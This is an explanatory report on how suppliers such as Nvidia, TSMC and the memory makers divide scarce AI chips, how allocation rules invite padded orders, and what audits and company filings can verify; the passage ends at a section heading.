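# Can Audits Verify Who Gets AI Chips? Transparency in the Supply Chain for AI Hardware

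## Where allocation decisions are made, and what it would mean to verify one

AI accelerators are chips for training and running AI models. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known, and Google designs a rival, the tensor processing unit (TPU). In late 2026, the companies that make accelerators and their parts cannot meet demand, so someone has to decide how much each customer gets and when, which the industry calls allocation.

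Suppliers make allocation decisions in private and publish little about them. Customers at the back of the queue and competition authorities mostly have to rely on what suppliers choose to say. To check a supplier's statement, an outsider would have to find out who made the decision and who kept a record of it, and these are often different companies because the supply chain is long.

### From chip designer to AI developer

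Nvidia designs its newest GPUs, the Rubin line, but owns no factory that could make them. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* cites estimates that Nvidia has over 80% of the market for GPUs used in AI. AMD is its nearest rival. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta also design accelerators, mainly for their own clouds, and some of them rely on outside partners. *AI Chip Components*, a dataset from the research group Epoch AI, lists Broadcom as Google's long-running partner and Marvell and Alchip among Amazon's. The designer decides how much production to book and which of its customers get the finished chips.

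TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs), makes the silicon. The OECD puts its share of contract manufacturing for the most advanced chips at 90%, and TSMC's own leadership said in 2024 that 99% of the world's AI accelerators used its technology. TSMC decides how many wafers each designer gets (a wafer is a disc of silicon that yields dozens of accelerator chips). AI firms are not its only customers, so accelerators can lose capacity to phone chips. According to *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026), supply-chain sources told the trade paper DigiTimes in September that Nvidia and Apple dominate TSMC's advanced capacity and that Amazon's chip unit, Annapurna Labs, had recently gained more of the 3-nanometre process.

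The processor needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside it in the same package. The only significant suppliers are SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, and SK Hynix reportedly has more than half the market. Each supplier decides how to divide its HBM among chip designers and how much factory space to give HBM rather than ordinary memory for phones and PCs.

TSMC then joins processor and memory using a process called CoWoS, and outside packaging firms are expanding to take on some of the work. TSMC decides whose chips get a place on its line. Epoch AI notes that packaging can't start until the memory arrives, so a designer with plenty of wafers but too little HBM ends up with a stock of half-finished chips. In the same dataset, Epoch AI assumes that the wafer is finished about ten weeks before the accelerator is sold and that packaging starts about two weeks later. A December delivery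 therefore depends on capacity that TSMC and the memory makers had allocated by September or earlier, and anyone investigating a late order would need records going back at least that far.

Server makers such as Dell, Supermicro and MSI build the packaged chips into machines. In many sales, Nvidia invoices the server maker, its "direct" customer, and the cloud company that buys the machine is an "indirect" one. Server makers also decide which models to stock and which buyer to serve next. One systems integrator told Martin (2026), in *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania*, that Dell or MSI would quote 12 to 16 weeks for a project when Supermicro, which had taken the risk of buying stock early, could ship in about two.

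The cloud companies are at the far end of the chain. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have over 60% of the general cloud market between them, and smaller firms such as CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda rent out AI computing and little else. A cloud company decides which AI developers can rent its machines and how many to keep for its own models. OpenAI and Anthropic rent on a huge scale, but they do not depend only on the cloud companies' decisions. In one case, Nvidia, the first company in the chain, is dealing more or less directly with OpenAI, the last. In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to guarantees of up to $105 billion for a campus in Ohio that will host Nvidia hardware, with limited exceptions, under leases to OpenAI, according to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*.

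### Why supply is short

Nvidia gave the clearest measure of the shortage in August. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that customers' forecasts pointed to a doubling of business in fiscal 2028 (roughly calendar 2027), but that Nvidia expected to grow by about 70% because it could not get enough supply (Nvidia, *Q2 2027 Earnings Call*, 2026). Analysts then expected revenue of about $411 billion for the current year, so the 30-point shortfall equals about $120 billion of equipment. Nvidia raised its growth outlook to about 75% in November (Kerravala, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, 2026). Demand still exceeded supply on 1 December, according to Kress (EconoTimes, *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return*, 2026).

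The demand side of that gap may be overstated, because it rests on what customers say they will want, and customers who expect rationing have a reason to ask for more than they need. The supply side is more reliable, since Nvidia derives it from purchase contracts it has already signed.

Memory is the worst bottleneck. Nvidia has relationships with all three HBM makers and still describes "extreme pricing conditions". Micron expects shortages to tighten through 2028 and has no "line of sight" to when supply and demand will balance (Morales, 2026, *Micron projects tightening RAM shortages through 2028 as it generates record profit*). Packaging is not much better. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" in July (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*), despite rapid growth. Industry reports collected by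 Epoch AI put capacity at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and at 90,000 to 110,000 by the end of 2026.

More packaging capacity is coming, but slowly. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) relays market talk of at least 200,000 wafers a month next year, but packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, so a machine that TSMC orders today won't add capacity before the summer of 2027. The strain has also spread to older manufacturing processes and outside packaging firms, which have been raising prices (Chen, 2026, *AI strains mature-node and packaging capacity*).

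Large buyers respond by committing to supply years ahead. Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in the quarter that ended in July, mainly for memory, and had reached $390 billion by late October. Those contracts protect Nvidia's customers but leave less for other companies' customers. In April 2026, when the published figure was nearer $100 billion, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whether the company's real advantage was that it had locked up the scarce parts. Huang said it was one of the things Nvidia could do that others would find hard.

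### What depends on the division

The division matters for competition policy at two points. First, chip designers compete for wafers, packaging and memory, and a designer that cannot get them has nothing to sell, however good its chip. Their shares do change. *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley expects AMD to use more CoWoS capacity in 2027 and Nvidia's share to fall. Second, cloud companies and AI developers compete for finished accelerators, and Nvidia has invested in some of these buyers while also selling to their competitors. It has put nearly $50 billion into leading AI labs, has invested in CoreWeave, and expects labs that it supports financially to bring in about a quarter of its business next year. This gives it an obvious reason to favour some customers over others, and its customers know it. Nvidia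 calls itself "a neutral partner" to national AI projects and to the smaller clouds, and nothing in its accounts contradicts that.

Governments, by contrast, worry about where the chips go. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, licenses exports of advanced chips. Nvidia told investors that licensed shipments of its H200 accelerator to customers based in China made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to July. The argument over such sales is about what the buyer might do with the chips and, in a shortage, also about whether each exported chip leaves a domestic buyer without one. Countries that buy accelerators for national AI projects face the reverse problem, since their plans depend on delivery dates that foreign companies set.

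Chip allocation matters for AI governance because computing power limits what developers can do. Nvidia says the leading labs' growth is "limited by compute", and though Nvidia has an interest in saying so, the labs' spending supports the claim. Proposals to monitor or restrict the largest training runs depend on somebody knowing who has the hardware. An order book gives early evidence of who will get it, often long before a data centre is running.

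### Four claims about one late order

Suppose a mid-sized cloud company ordered 10,000 accelerators in January for delivery in June. In May its server maker tells it that most will arrive in December. The delay might have begun with a memory maker, on TSMC's packaging line, in Nvidia's schedule or in the server maker's own warehouse, and the server maker need not say which. If the cloud company asks why, it may get any of four kinds of claim.

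| Kind of claim | What the company might hear | Records that would test it | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Quantity:** how many units a customer received in a given period | "You received 2,000 chips by the end of June" | Invoices, shipping papers, serial numbers, the buyer's log of deliveries | Chip designer, server maker and cloud company, each for its own part of the journey |
| **Rule:** that the supplier divided supply by a stated rule | "We fill orders in the sequence in which they arrive" | Every customer's dated orders and later changes, the written rule, exceptions to it, the delivery schedule | Whichever supplier runs the queue |
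| **Displacement:** that supplying one customer did, or did not, take supply from another | "Nobody else's order pushed yours back" | Supply plans from before and after the other order, stock levels, packaging slots, memory deliveries | Chip designer, TSMC and the memory makers |
| **Motive:** why the supplier favoured or delayed a customer | "Your building wasn't ready. It has nothing to do with your buying from AMD" | Emails, minutes, messages, testimony from whoever set the schedule | The supplier's managers, if anyone wrote the reason down |

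The cloud company can check the quantity claim about itself by counting the boxes it received. It cannot do this for a competitor, and Nvidia's invoices might not settle the matter, because an invoice to a server maker need not show where the machine ended up. Dates also cause trouble, because a chip that leaves the designer in late June and reaches the data centre in July falls into different quarters depending on whose records an auditor uses. These are ordinary accounting problems that a patient auditor with access to both sets of books could solve.

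A rule claim is harder to verify because it covers every customer. A customer's own paperwork shows when it ordered, but not who ordered before it. Nvidia has publicly made such a claim. In April 2026, Huang said that the company does not raise its prices when demand is high and works through a queue, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *CEO Jensen Huang Says NVIDIA ‘Never’ Sells Chips to the Highest Bidder* (2026) reports. A summary on the industry site SemiWiki adds that Nvidia looks at forecasts and purchase orders, considers whether the customer's data centre is ready, and then goes by the timing of the order. Customers whose buildings are unfinished may drop down the list.

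Because of that condition, an auditor would need Nvidia's assessment of each site as well as time stamps, and would need to know that Nvidia made the assessment before the chips shipped. If the cloud company's site had no power in June, Nvidia could have served a later order first and kept to its rule, but time stamps alone would make this look like queue-jumping. If Nvidia's staff can judge readiness afterwards and without written criteria, they can reconcile almost any sequence of deliveries with the rule.

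Whether one customer's order displaced another's depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose Nvidia shipped 8,000 accelerators to a larger cloud company in June. Those chips came at the smaller company's expense only if they would have suited its order and Nvidia would have had them anyway. The larger company may have committed early enough for Nvidia to buy extra memory for its order, in which case the order added to supply. In August, Nvidia announced that Amazon would deploy an additional 2 million GPUs, starting that quarter and running into fiscal 2029. An outsider cannot tell from the announcement whether Nvidia has secured new capacity to match or other customers will wait longer. To find out, an investigator would have to compare Nvidia's supply plans from before and after the deal against what TSMC and the memory makers had promised, and none of those companies has all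 of that information.

A supplier can delay a customer for a bad reason and never write it down, so emails that reveal no bad motive prove little. If the delivery records show that the supplier applied its rule strictly, an accusation of personal favouritism in this case looks weak, but the records cannot show why the supplier chose that rule. A readiness test is a sensible way to keep expensive chips from sitting unused, and it also helps customers rich enough to have finished buildings waiting.

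### Publishing, disclosing and auditing

People who call for more openness about chip supply can mean any of three arrangements. One is public transparency, where the supplier publishes information that anyone can read. Nvidia already publishes some, reporting $48.7 billion of revenue from the largest cloud companies in the quarter to July and $40.3 billion from its other data-centre customers. In the same document, it says it moved one company from the second group to the first, but doesn't name it. TSMC publishes its revenue by process generation but, as Epoch AI notes, does not directly disclose its packaging capacity, and outsiders have to estimate such figures. Customers see a little more than the public does. Huang said in 2024 that the big cloud providers "know quantities and of course allocation" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). Knowing its own allocation helps a customer plan, but doesn't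 help it judge whether the supplier treated it fairly.

A supplier can tell a government much more in confidence than it would publish, including customers' names, order dates and prices, because competitors won't see the information. Export licence applications already work roughly like this for sales that need a licence. But the supplier writes the documents itself, so an agency that doesn't compare them with other evidence is relying on the supplier's word.

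In an independent audit, someone with no stake in the result chooses which records to examine, checks them against other evidence and gives an opinion on a particular claim. Auditors distinguish two levels of confidence, which they call assurance. Under limited assurance, the auditor reports finding nothing to suggest that the claim is wrong. Reasonable assurance requires much more testing, and the auditor states that the claim is correct in all material respects. Neither level requires the supplier to publish its order book, because the auditor can read all of it privately and release only a one-paragraph opinion.

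The cloud company with the late order could get any one of these without the other two. If its supplier published every customer's quarterly total, the company could compare its total with the others but would still have to trust that the published figures were accurate. A government agency could read the whole order book and tell the company nothing. An auditor could confirm with reasonable assurance that 2,000 chips arrived by the end of June but miss that a later order was filled before the company's, because nobody had asked the auditor to test whether the supplier followed the rule.

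## How suppliers divide a short supply, and why order books mislead

An auditor has to know a supplier's rule for dividing scarce chips before checking whether the supplier followed it. Suppliers can choose from several rules, and some rules give customers a good reason to order more chips than they need. When customers do that, the order book overstates the shortage, and nobody can work out the true shortage from the orders alone.

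### One shipment, six ways to divide it

Suppose a supplier can ship 100 accelerators this quarter, but three cloud companies need a total of 140. Alder needs 60, Birch needs 50 and Cedar needs 30.

The supplier could divide the chips in proportion to orders. If each buyer orders what it needs, orders come to 140 and the supplier fills about 71% of each: 42.9 for Alder, 35.7 for Birch and 21.4 for Cedar. But if Alder doubles its order to 120, orders come to 200 and the supplier fills half of each, so Alder gets the 60 it needs while Birch drops to 25 and Cedar to 15. If Birch and Cedar respond by doubling their orders too, all three get the same number of chips as when they ordered honestly, but the order book now shows demand for 280.

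Under capped equal shares, a customer gains nothing by exaggerating its order. The supplier offers each customer a third of the chips, or 33.3. Cedar takes only the 30 it ordered, and the supplier splits the leftover 3.3 between the other two, which brings them to 35 each. Alder would get 35 whether it ordered 120 or 1,200. The rule's weakness is that it depends on counting customers. If Alder sets up a subsidiary and each company orders 30, the supplier sees four customers and gives each of them 25, so Alder collects 50 in total. To catch this, an auditor would have to check whether any of the customers share an owner or own one another.

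A supplier can also ignore current orders and divide its chips according to past purchases. If Alder bought half of last year's chips, Birch 40% and Cedar 10%, they get 50, 40 and 10 this year. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997) report in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* that General Motors rationed scarce cars among its dealers this way, and that Texas Instruments and Hewlett-Packard did the same with fast-moving products. This method is hard on newcomers. Cedar gets a third of what it needs because it bought few chips last year.

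With prepaid reservations, the supplier sells priority in advance. Say Alder paid a deposit a year ago for 60 chips. The supplier fills that reservation and divides the other 40 between Birch and Cedar in proportion to their orders, giving them 25 and 15. Alder's padded order produced the same deliveries, so an auditor could not tell from the shipping records alone whether Alder had paid a deposit or padded its order.

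In a queue, the supplier fills orders by date. If Alder ordered first and Cedar last, Alder gets 60, Birch gets the remaining 40 and Cedar gets nothing. This gives customers a reason to order before they know what they need.

| How the supplier divides 100 chips | Alder (needs 60) | Birch (needs 50) | Cedar (needs 30) | How a customer could gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to honest orders | 42.9 | 35.7 | 21.4 | Order more than it needs |
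| In proportion, Alder orders 120 | 60 | 25 | 15 | Outbid Alder's exaggeration |
| Capped equal shares | 35 | 35 | 30 | Pose as two customers |
| Past purchases | 50 | 40 | 10 | Buy more than it needs in slack times |
| Alder's prepaid reservation, then in proportion | 60 | 25 | 15 | Pay earlier |
| Queue, with Alder first and Cedar last | 60 | 40 | 0 | Order earlier |

Managers can also decide case by case, which could produce any row of the table. For example, *Capacity Allocation Using Past Sales* (Cachon and Lariviere, 1999) mentions that Porsche threatened to withhold cars from dealers who charged more than the list price for the new Boxster. Other car makers give new dealerships extra cars to help them get started, or protect a dealer who lost sales to a flood. These exceptions may be sensible, but an auditor can't recalculate them from a formula and would have to trace each one to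 the person who made it.

### Why customers exaggerate

Lee and colleagues showed mathematically that padding an order can be rational. In their model, a manufacturer sells one product to several identical retailers, who place their orders before anyone knows how much the manufacturer will produce. If output falls short of total orders, the manufacturer divides it among the retailers in proportion to their orders. Otherwise, every retailer gets its full order and must keep it. A retailer loses *p* on each unit of demand it can't meet and *h* on each unit left over.

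With no risk of rationing, the retailer would order enough that its chance of covering all its demand equals *p*/(*p* + *h*). For example, if a missing unit costs nine times as much as a leftover one, the retailer orders enough to cover all its demand nine times out of ten.

A retailer that orders slightly more than the best quantity loses almost nothing if supply is ample, because small departures from that quantity hardly matter. If supply is short, the larger order gets it more of a product it badly wants. So as long as a shortage is a real possibility, every retailer orders more than it would in normal times.

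The risk of ample supply limits how much retailers pad their orders, because they might have to pay for everything they ordered. Without that risk, orders may have no natural limit. Lariviere and Cachon (1999), in *An Equilibrium Analysis of Linear, Proportional and Uniform Allocation of Scarce Capacity*, found that proportional division may leave no stable set of orders, and a customer can then justify any order above its need, however large. Alder, Birch and Cedar are in this position if they pay only for what arrives. To get what they need, they would have to place 60%, 50% and 30% of all orders. Those shares add up to 140%, so at least one of them always has a reason to order more. Under capped equal shares, Lariviere and Cachon found exactly one stable outcome, in which each customer orders the amount it wants.

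Suppliers don't all use rules that induce truthful orders, partly because of the effect on profits. Cachon and Lariviere (1999), in *Capacity Choice and Allocation*, found that such rules can leave the supplier and its customers with lower profits than rules that invite exaggeration. Capped equal shares also ignore customers' size. If Alder has a large data centre that is useless half-empty, it still gets no more than Birch.

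Allocating by past purchases removes the reason to pad orders, but it may lead customers to buy more than they otherwise would. In *Capacity Allocation Using Past Sales*, Cachon and Lariviere model two dealers over two periods, where demand is low in the first and there may be a shortage in the second. The supplier sets aside for the bigger seller a quantity equal to its lead in first-period sales, then splits the rest equally. With 100 cars to divide, a dealer that sold 40 when the other sold 30 is guaranteed 55, and the other is guaranteed 45. Both dealers therefore sell more in the first period than is profitable, and because both do it, neither gets ahead. The supplier gains, and its gain can exceed the dealers' loss if the shortage is mild, but the dealers lose more than the supplier gains if the shortage is severe.

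A cloud company might likewise buy accelerators it barely needs this year in order to protect its share of next year's supply. An auditor would find genuine invoices for the deliveries but still overestimate the company's needs.

These models are greatly simplified. The two car dealers sell in separate markets and compete only for supply, whereas cloud companies also compete for customers. According to Fortune (2024), Nvidia's buyers see each chip they receive as putting rivals who missed out at a disadvantage, which should make them more eager to pad their orders. But few companies can afford to bluff with orders for billions of dollars of equipment, especially if they have to pay a deposit. The theory implies that AI companies have a motive to exaggerate, but it can't be used to estimate how much they do.

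### What an auditor can learn from orders

An auditor might find orders for 120, 100 and 60 chips and deliveries of 42.9, 35.7 and 21.4. Cedar, which ordered 60, appears to be 38.6 chips short, but if it really needed only 30, it is 8.6 short. The auditor can't tell from the order book which shortfall is real. Lee and colleagues warn that when customers expect rationing, their orders may have "little or even negative" value as information.

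The distortion can grow along the supply chain. In the same paper, wholesalers pad their orders when they expect the manufacturer to run short, and retailers pad theirs when they expect the wholesalers to run short. Similarly, a cloud company could pad its order to a server maker, which could then add its own padding when it orders from Nvidia. The cloud company might also order the same machines from both Dell and Supermicro, planning to cancel the slower order, so its demand would be counted twice. Orders can also understate demand, since a small company that expects to get nothing may not order.

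An auditor would learn more from what customers do with the chips they have than from their orders. Lee and colleagues recommend that manufacturers collect their customers' sales and stock figures. For accelerators, the equivalent would be how many are running, how many are still in boxes and how much power the data center has. Cancellations are useful too. If a customer cancels half its orders as soon as supply improves, there's a good chance it never needed the chips, though its plans may have changed.

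The terms of an order also affect how seriously to take it. Lee and colleagues describe a common type of contract in which the buyer sends a forecast 18 weeks before delivery. The buyer may change the quantity by up to 30% four weeks later and by up to 15% four weeks after that, when the order becomes binding. These terms give a buyer less room to inflate its order than free cancellation would. A non-refundable deposit is even stronger evidence of demand, but a rich company may pay one as insurance, so the deposit shows only that the company values the option of having the chips, not that it will use them all.

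### How Nvidia says it divides its chips

Nvidia has become more specific in public about how it allocates chips. On an earnings call in February 2024, Huang said "We allocate fairly" and that Nvidia tried to avoid "allocating unnecessarily", according to Fortune. No auditor could test that claim without knowing what he considers fair. In July 2025, an interviewer asked how he handled requests from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman. "Place a PO" (purchase order), Huang replied. "That's it." Benzinga's *As Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg And Sam Altman Chase Nvidia AI Chips* also reports that Nvidia now tells its partners about future products a year ahead so they can plan.

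In April 2026, Huang gave Patel the fullest account of the queue and its exception for customers whose data centres aren't ready. He said customers must place an order to join the queue and that a forecast alone isn't enough. He presented the exception as a way to keep Nvidia's own production moving.

Patel asked Huang about the common belief that Nvidia spreads its chips around to keep smaller clouds such as CoreWeave, Crusoe and Lambda in business. Huang said the premise was "just wrong". He also denied a story that Musk and Oracle's Larry Ellison had begged him for GPUs over dinner. He said that the dinner took place but there was no begging, and that they just had to place an order.

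Press accounts suggest a more hands-on process. The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia*, published in late November 2026, says that Huang has always closely watched how Nvidia divides its chips among cloud customers. A chief executive can watch a first-come, first-served queue without interfering with it, but such close attention would be harder to explain if the rule were applied automatically.

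### Helping customers into the queue

Nvidia can also influence who gets chips by helping customers pay for them. Patel asked how Nvidia could take credit for the existence of small cloud companies without favouring them. Huang said that Nvidia invests in those that come to it for help, if they have a business plan and expertise and need the money to get started. He also said that he would rather leave financing to financiers, and that when Nvidia invests in one developer of AI models, it invests in all of them to avoid picking winners.

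In August 2026 Nvidia announced partnerships with Apollo, BlackRock, Goldman Sachs and others to raise more than $500 billion of outside capital for AI infrastructure over time, according to a notice carried by I-Connect007. Nvidia has a commercial motive for building up new buyers. It increasingly depends on a handful of companies, some of which may cut back, as The Information's *Nvidia’s Growing Dependence On a Few Big Customers* explained in September. By November, The Information's *Jensen Huang’s Job May Be Even More Difficult Now* described "intensifying questions" about how much Nvidia had committed to customers such as small cloud providers.

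This makes the queue hard to audit. Suppose Cedar can't afford any chips until Nvidia backs it. It then places an order, finishes its building on time and receives its chips before Birch, whose building is late. An auditor who checked the order dates and the state of both buildings would correctly find that Nvidia had followed its rule, even though Cedar owes its place in the queue to Nvidia's money. To find out why Nvidia backed Cedar, the auditor would also need the investment documents, which may be kept separately from the sales records.

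### Nvidia as a customer

Nvidia pays its own suppliers in advance for priority. *NVIDIA Expands Commitments With Supply Chain Partners* (Nvidia, 2026) announced new agreements for substrates, the layered boards on which chip packages sit. One supplier, Kinsus, plans to increase the capacity it dedicates to Nvidia by more than 3.5 times. Production should begin in the second half of 2027, and Kinsus aims to have the extra capacity in place by the third quarter of 2028. The packaging firm SPIL will also dedicate more capacity to Nvidia by mid-2029, with multibillion-dollar funding from Nvidia.

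Nvidia puts its agreements with Amkor, another packaging firm, at nearly $3 billion, including prepayments. Amkor (2026) announced the first, worth $1.5 billion, in July. Samsung Electro-Mechanics and Nvidia are jointly investing in dedicated substrate lines in South Korea, according to Evertiq's *Nvidia and Samsung Electro-Mechanics co-invest in ABF substrate capacity* (2026). In June, Nvidia's *NVIDIA and SK hynix Announce Multiyear Technology Partnership* (2026) described a memory agreement that covers supply as well as joint development. Uko's *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (2026) concludes that Nvidia is reserving capacity at nearly every stage of its supply chain.

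AMD and the biggest cloud companies were also locking in substrate capacity through 2028 and pressing suppliers to plan for 2029 and 2030, Wang (2026) reported in August in *AI chip demand revives co-investment deals as ABF substrate capacity fills*. By October, AMD had invested in suppliers' expansion, according to Wang (2026) in *AMD, Nvidia target substrate capacity amid 4x expansion constraints*.

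Whether these deals take supply from competitors is disputed. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* (2026) argues that Nvidia's buying "effectively denies its rivals access to sufficient production capacity" at TSMC and elsewhere. Nvidia presents the deals as expanding capacity, and Huang told Patel that suppliers invest because they know Nvidia can buy their output and sell it on.

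Both descriptions could be right about different contracts. If Kinsus builds a line only because Nvidia has committed to it, AMD loses nothing directly, but if Nvidia reserves an existing line at a full factory, another customer has to go without. Even a new line uses machines and materials that competitors may want. The agreements Nvidia describes are mostly for new capacity, which supports its side of the argument, as does Morgan Stanley's forecast that AMD's share of TSMC's packaging will rise. But a press release can't show what Kinsus would have built for other customers.

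TSMC, the most important supplier, may be harder to investigate. Huang told Patel that Nvidia and TSMC "don't have a legal contract" after nearly 30 years of business, and that "rough justice" evens things out between them. He presumably meant that they have no overall agreement, since Nvidia's reported purchase commitments include orders from foundries. If so, an auditor could confirm what TSMC delivered but might struggle to find out what it had promised.

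### What buyers can get in writing

Buyers further down the chain often deal with a distributor, whose rules may differ from Nvidia's. *The challenges of sourcing GPUs as AI demand surges*, an analysis by the law firm Pinsent Masons, says that distributors commonly give priority to established customers, large companies, buyers who commit for several years, projects already under way and anyone who buys a complete system instead of bare GPUs. A company could therefore believe it was early in Nvidia's queue and still be behind one of the distributor's regular customers.

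Distributors increasingly want binding orders, minimum volumes and deposits. Pinsent Masons argue that distributors are in effect selling the right to receive a GPU on a future date, much as shipyards sell building slots years ahead. Some contracts fix the price only at shipment, and others charge a non-refundable reservation fee with the full price to follow. Fixed prices are relatively uncommon in a severe shortage because the distributor would have to absorb any increase. So even if Nvidia doesn't raise its prices when demand is high, as Huang promises, a buyer's distributor still might.

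Lawyers at Pinsent Masons advise buyers to settle who bears the loss if a supplier further up the chain delays, cuts or reprioritises deliveries, and what happens to the deposit if they cancel. Under such a clause, a customer can get its money back without anyone establishing why its chips were late. The lawyers also mention audit rights, but they list them with export controls, sanctions and restrictions on end users, so they probably mean a right to audit the buyer. A buyer that wanted to inspect the distributor's queue, or have an independent auditor do it, would have to negotiate that right separately.

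### Claims that the shortage is artificial

In autumn 2026, reports of a chip surplus began to appear alongside reports of a shortage. TechRadar's *Is the GPU stock crisis down to real shortages* (2026) relays an October report by Business Insider that Amazon was buying more racks of AI GPUs than it could install. In November, the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia's hardware had become too expensive even for major cloud companies and that an "avalanche" of wafers and memory was heading for Nvidia. According to the summary of that story in *Jensen Huang Was Allegedly Making Graphics Cards Hard to Obtain on Purpose* (Tangermann, 2026), Huang responded with more financing for small cloud companies, hoping they would absorb some of the stock.

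Ed Zitron, a critic of the AI industry, goes much further. He theorizes that Nvidia is "channel stuffing", or pushing more AI chips on its customers than they can use, at the expense of gamers who want graphics cards. He also claims that about half of the chips Nvidia sells are sitting in warehouses. Tangermann reports speculation that Nvidia created the illusion of a shortage to justify its prices, but cites no internal document or chip count to support it and includes no reply from Nvidia.

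Nvidia has said publicly that it doesn't raise prices with demand and that demand still exceeds supply. These statements contradict the idea but don't address the reported stockpiles.

An auditor could test the theory that Nvidia is holding chips back by counting Nvidia's and its suppliers' inventory, and the theory that it is overloading customers by counting the stock in their warehouses. Amazon's spare racks, if Business Insider is right about them, can be explained without a scheme by Nvidia. A company that expects rationing has good reason to take chips when it can get them, and Amazon may be waiting for buildings and power. The racks are harder to reconcile with Huang's account of the queue, because under his readiness test a customer that couldn't install its chips might have had to wait while Nvidia supplied one that could.

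## What company filings reveal about customers

Outsiders can't count the racks in Amazon's data centers, but they can read the financial filings that stock-market rules require suppliers and buyers to publish. These filings are the best public evidence of who gets AI chips, because companies that mislead investors face lawsuits and fines. However, the rules are meant to inform investors, who mainly want to know how much a supplier would suffer if a big customer left, and a supplier can disclose that without naming the customer.

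### The 10% rule

Under the US accounting standard ASC 280, a company must report each customer that accounts for 10% or more of its revenue, including the amount and which part of the business made the sales, but it doesn't have to name the customer. The international standard IFRS 8, which companies in Taiwan and South Korea follow in local versions, has nearly the same requirement. Both standards treat companies under common control as one customer, so a cloud company can't avoid the threshold by splitting its orders among subsidiaries if the supplier knows who owns them.

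Until late 2020, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) required a company to name any customer that made up at least 10% of its revenue if losing that customer would seriously harm the business. The SEC replaced that rule with a general requirement that companies describe their dependence on certain customers where it matters to investors.

Nvidia reports these figures in annual (10-K) and quarterly (10-Q) filings. Its fiscal 2026 ended on 25 January 2026. An outside auditor checks the annual accounts to provide reasonable assurance, and according to Nvidia's *Form 10-K* (2026), the auditor also assessed the company's internal financial controls. The quarterly accounts get a lighter review.

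The table shows what Nvidia, TSMC and Samsung report. The dollar amounts for Nvidia are its rounded percentages multiplied by its revenue, so the largest customer's figure for fiscal 2026 could be off by about $1 billion.

| Supplier and period | Largest customers' share of revenue | Approximate amount | Named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, fiscal 2024 | 13% | $7.9 billion | No |
| Nvidia, fiscal 2025 | 12%, 11%, 11% | $15.7 billion, $14.4 billion, $14.4 billion | No |
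| Nvidia, fiscal 2026 | 22%, 14% | $47.5 billion, $30.2 billion | No |
| Nvidia, half-year to 26 July 2026 | 16%, 15%, 13% | $28.5 billion, $26.7 billion, $23.1 billion | No |
| Nvidia, quarter to 26 July 2026 | 16% | $15.4 billion | No |
| TSMC, 2024 | 22%, 12% | NT$630 billion, NT$350 billion | No ("Customer A" and "Customer B") |
| Samsung, Korean business reports | Combined share of the top five only | No individual amounts | Yes, in alphabetical order |

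Samsung names major customers, including Apple, but doesn't disclose how much they buy. Readers also can't tell whether Apple buys memory or screens. SK Hynix has to report the revenue from any customer that accounts for at least 10% of its total, but it can leave out the name. Micron follows US rules and has sometimes named customers anyway. In 2019 it reported that Huawei accounted for about 13% of its revenue over half a year.

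The customer percentages normally appear in Nvidia's 10-Q, which can arrive late. Nvidia announced its results for the October quarter on 17 November, but Seyfferth (2026), in *Nvidia reicht Quartalsbericht bei der SEC erst später ein*, reported that the company was filing the full 10-Q later than usual.

The most frequent figures come from Taiwan, where listed companies must publish each month's revenue by the 10th of the next month. These include TSMC and big server makers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron. A jump in Quanta's June sales suggests that it shipped a lot of machines that month. But the companies only have to publish a total, without naming customers, and Foxconn's total includes revenue from iPhones.

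### When the customer is a server maker

Suppose Nvidia sells $100 billion of chips in a year. Alder, one of the imaginary cloud companies from the rationing example, buys $9 billion directly and another $9 billion through a server maker. The server maker also buys $6 billion for its other clients. Nvidia must report the server maker, which accounts for 15% of its sales, but not Alder, even though Alder ends up with 18% of the chips.

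In fiscal 2024, Nvidia's only direct customer above the threshold accounted for 13% of revenue, but Nvidia estimated in that year's annual report that one indirect customer, buying mainly through system integrators and distributors, accounted for about 19%. Nvidia has since disclosed less. *Segment Information*, the note on major customers in its fiscal 2026 accounts, gives percentages only for direct customers.

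The direct customers are a mixed group. Nvidia lists board makers, distributors, server makers, cloud companies, AI developers and system integrators among them.

Nvidia's figures for the first half of fiscal 2027 show that direct purchases can be misleading. Three direct customers each accounted for at least 13% of revenue over the half-year, but only one customer reached 10% in the second quarter. At least two of the three must therefore have cut their purchases from more than $12 billion each in the first quarter to less than $9.7 billion in the second, even though Nvidia's total revenue rose 18%.

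Direct purchases by two of Nvidia's biggest customers fell by a fifth or more between those quarters, but this doesn't show that Nvidia cut their supply. Revenue from customers with headquarters in the US fell from $63.8 billion to $60.1 billion, while revenue from Taiwanese customers rose from $12.0 billion to $27.0 billion. Some American companies probably started buying more of their machines through Taiwanese server makers. If so, those companies may have received more chips than before, but Nvidia doesn't publish the figures needed to confirm this.

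Nvidia probably records or estimates who the final buyers of its chips are. It divides its data-centre revenue between "Hyperscale", which it defines as the public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies, and everyone else. It couldn't do this sensibly if it counted every sale through a server maker as a sale to the server maker.

### Where the customer is

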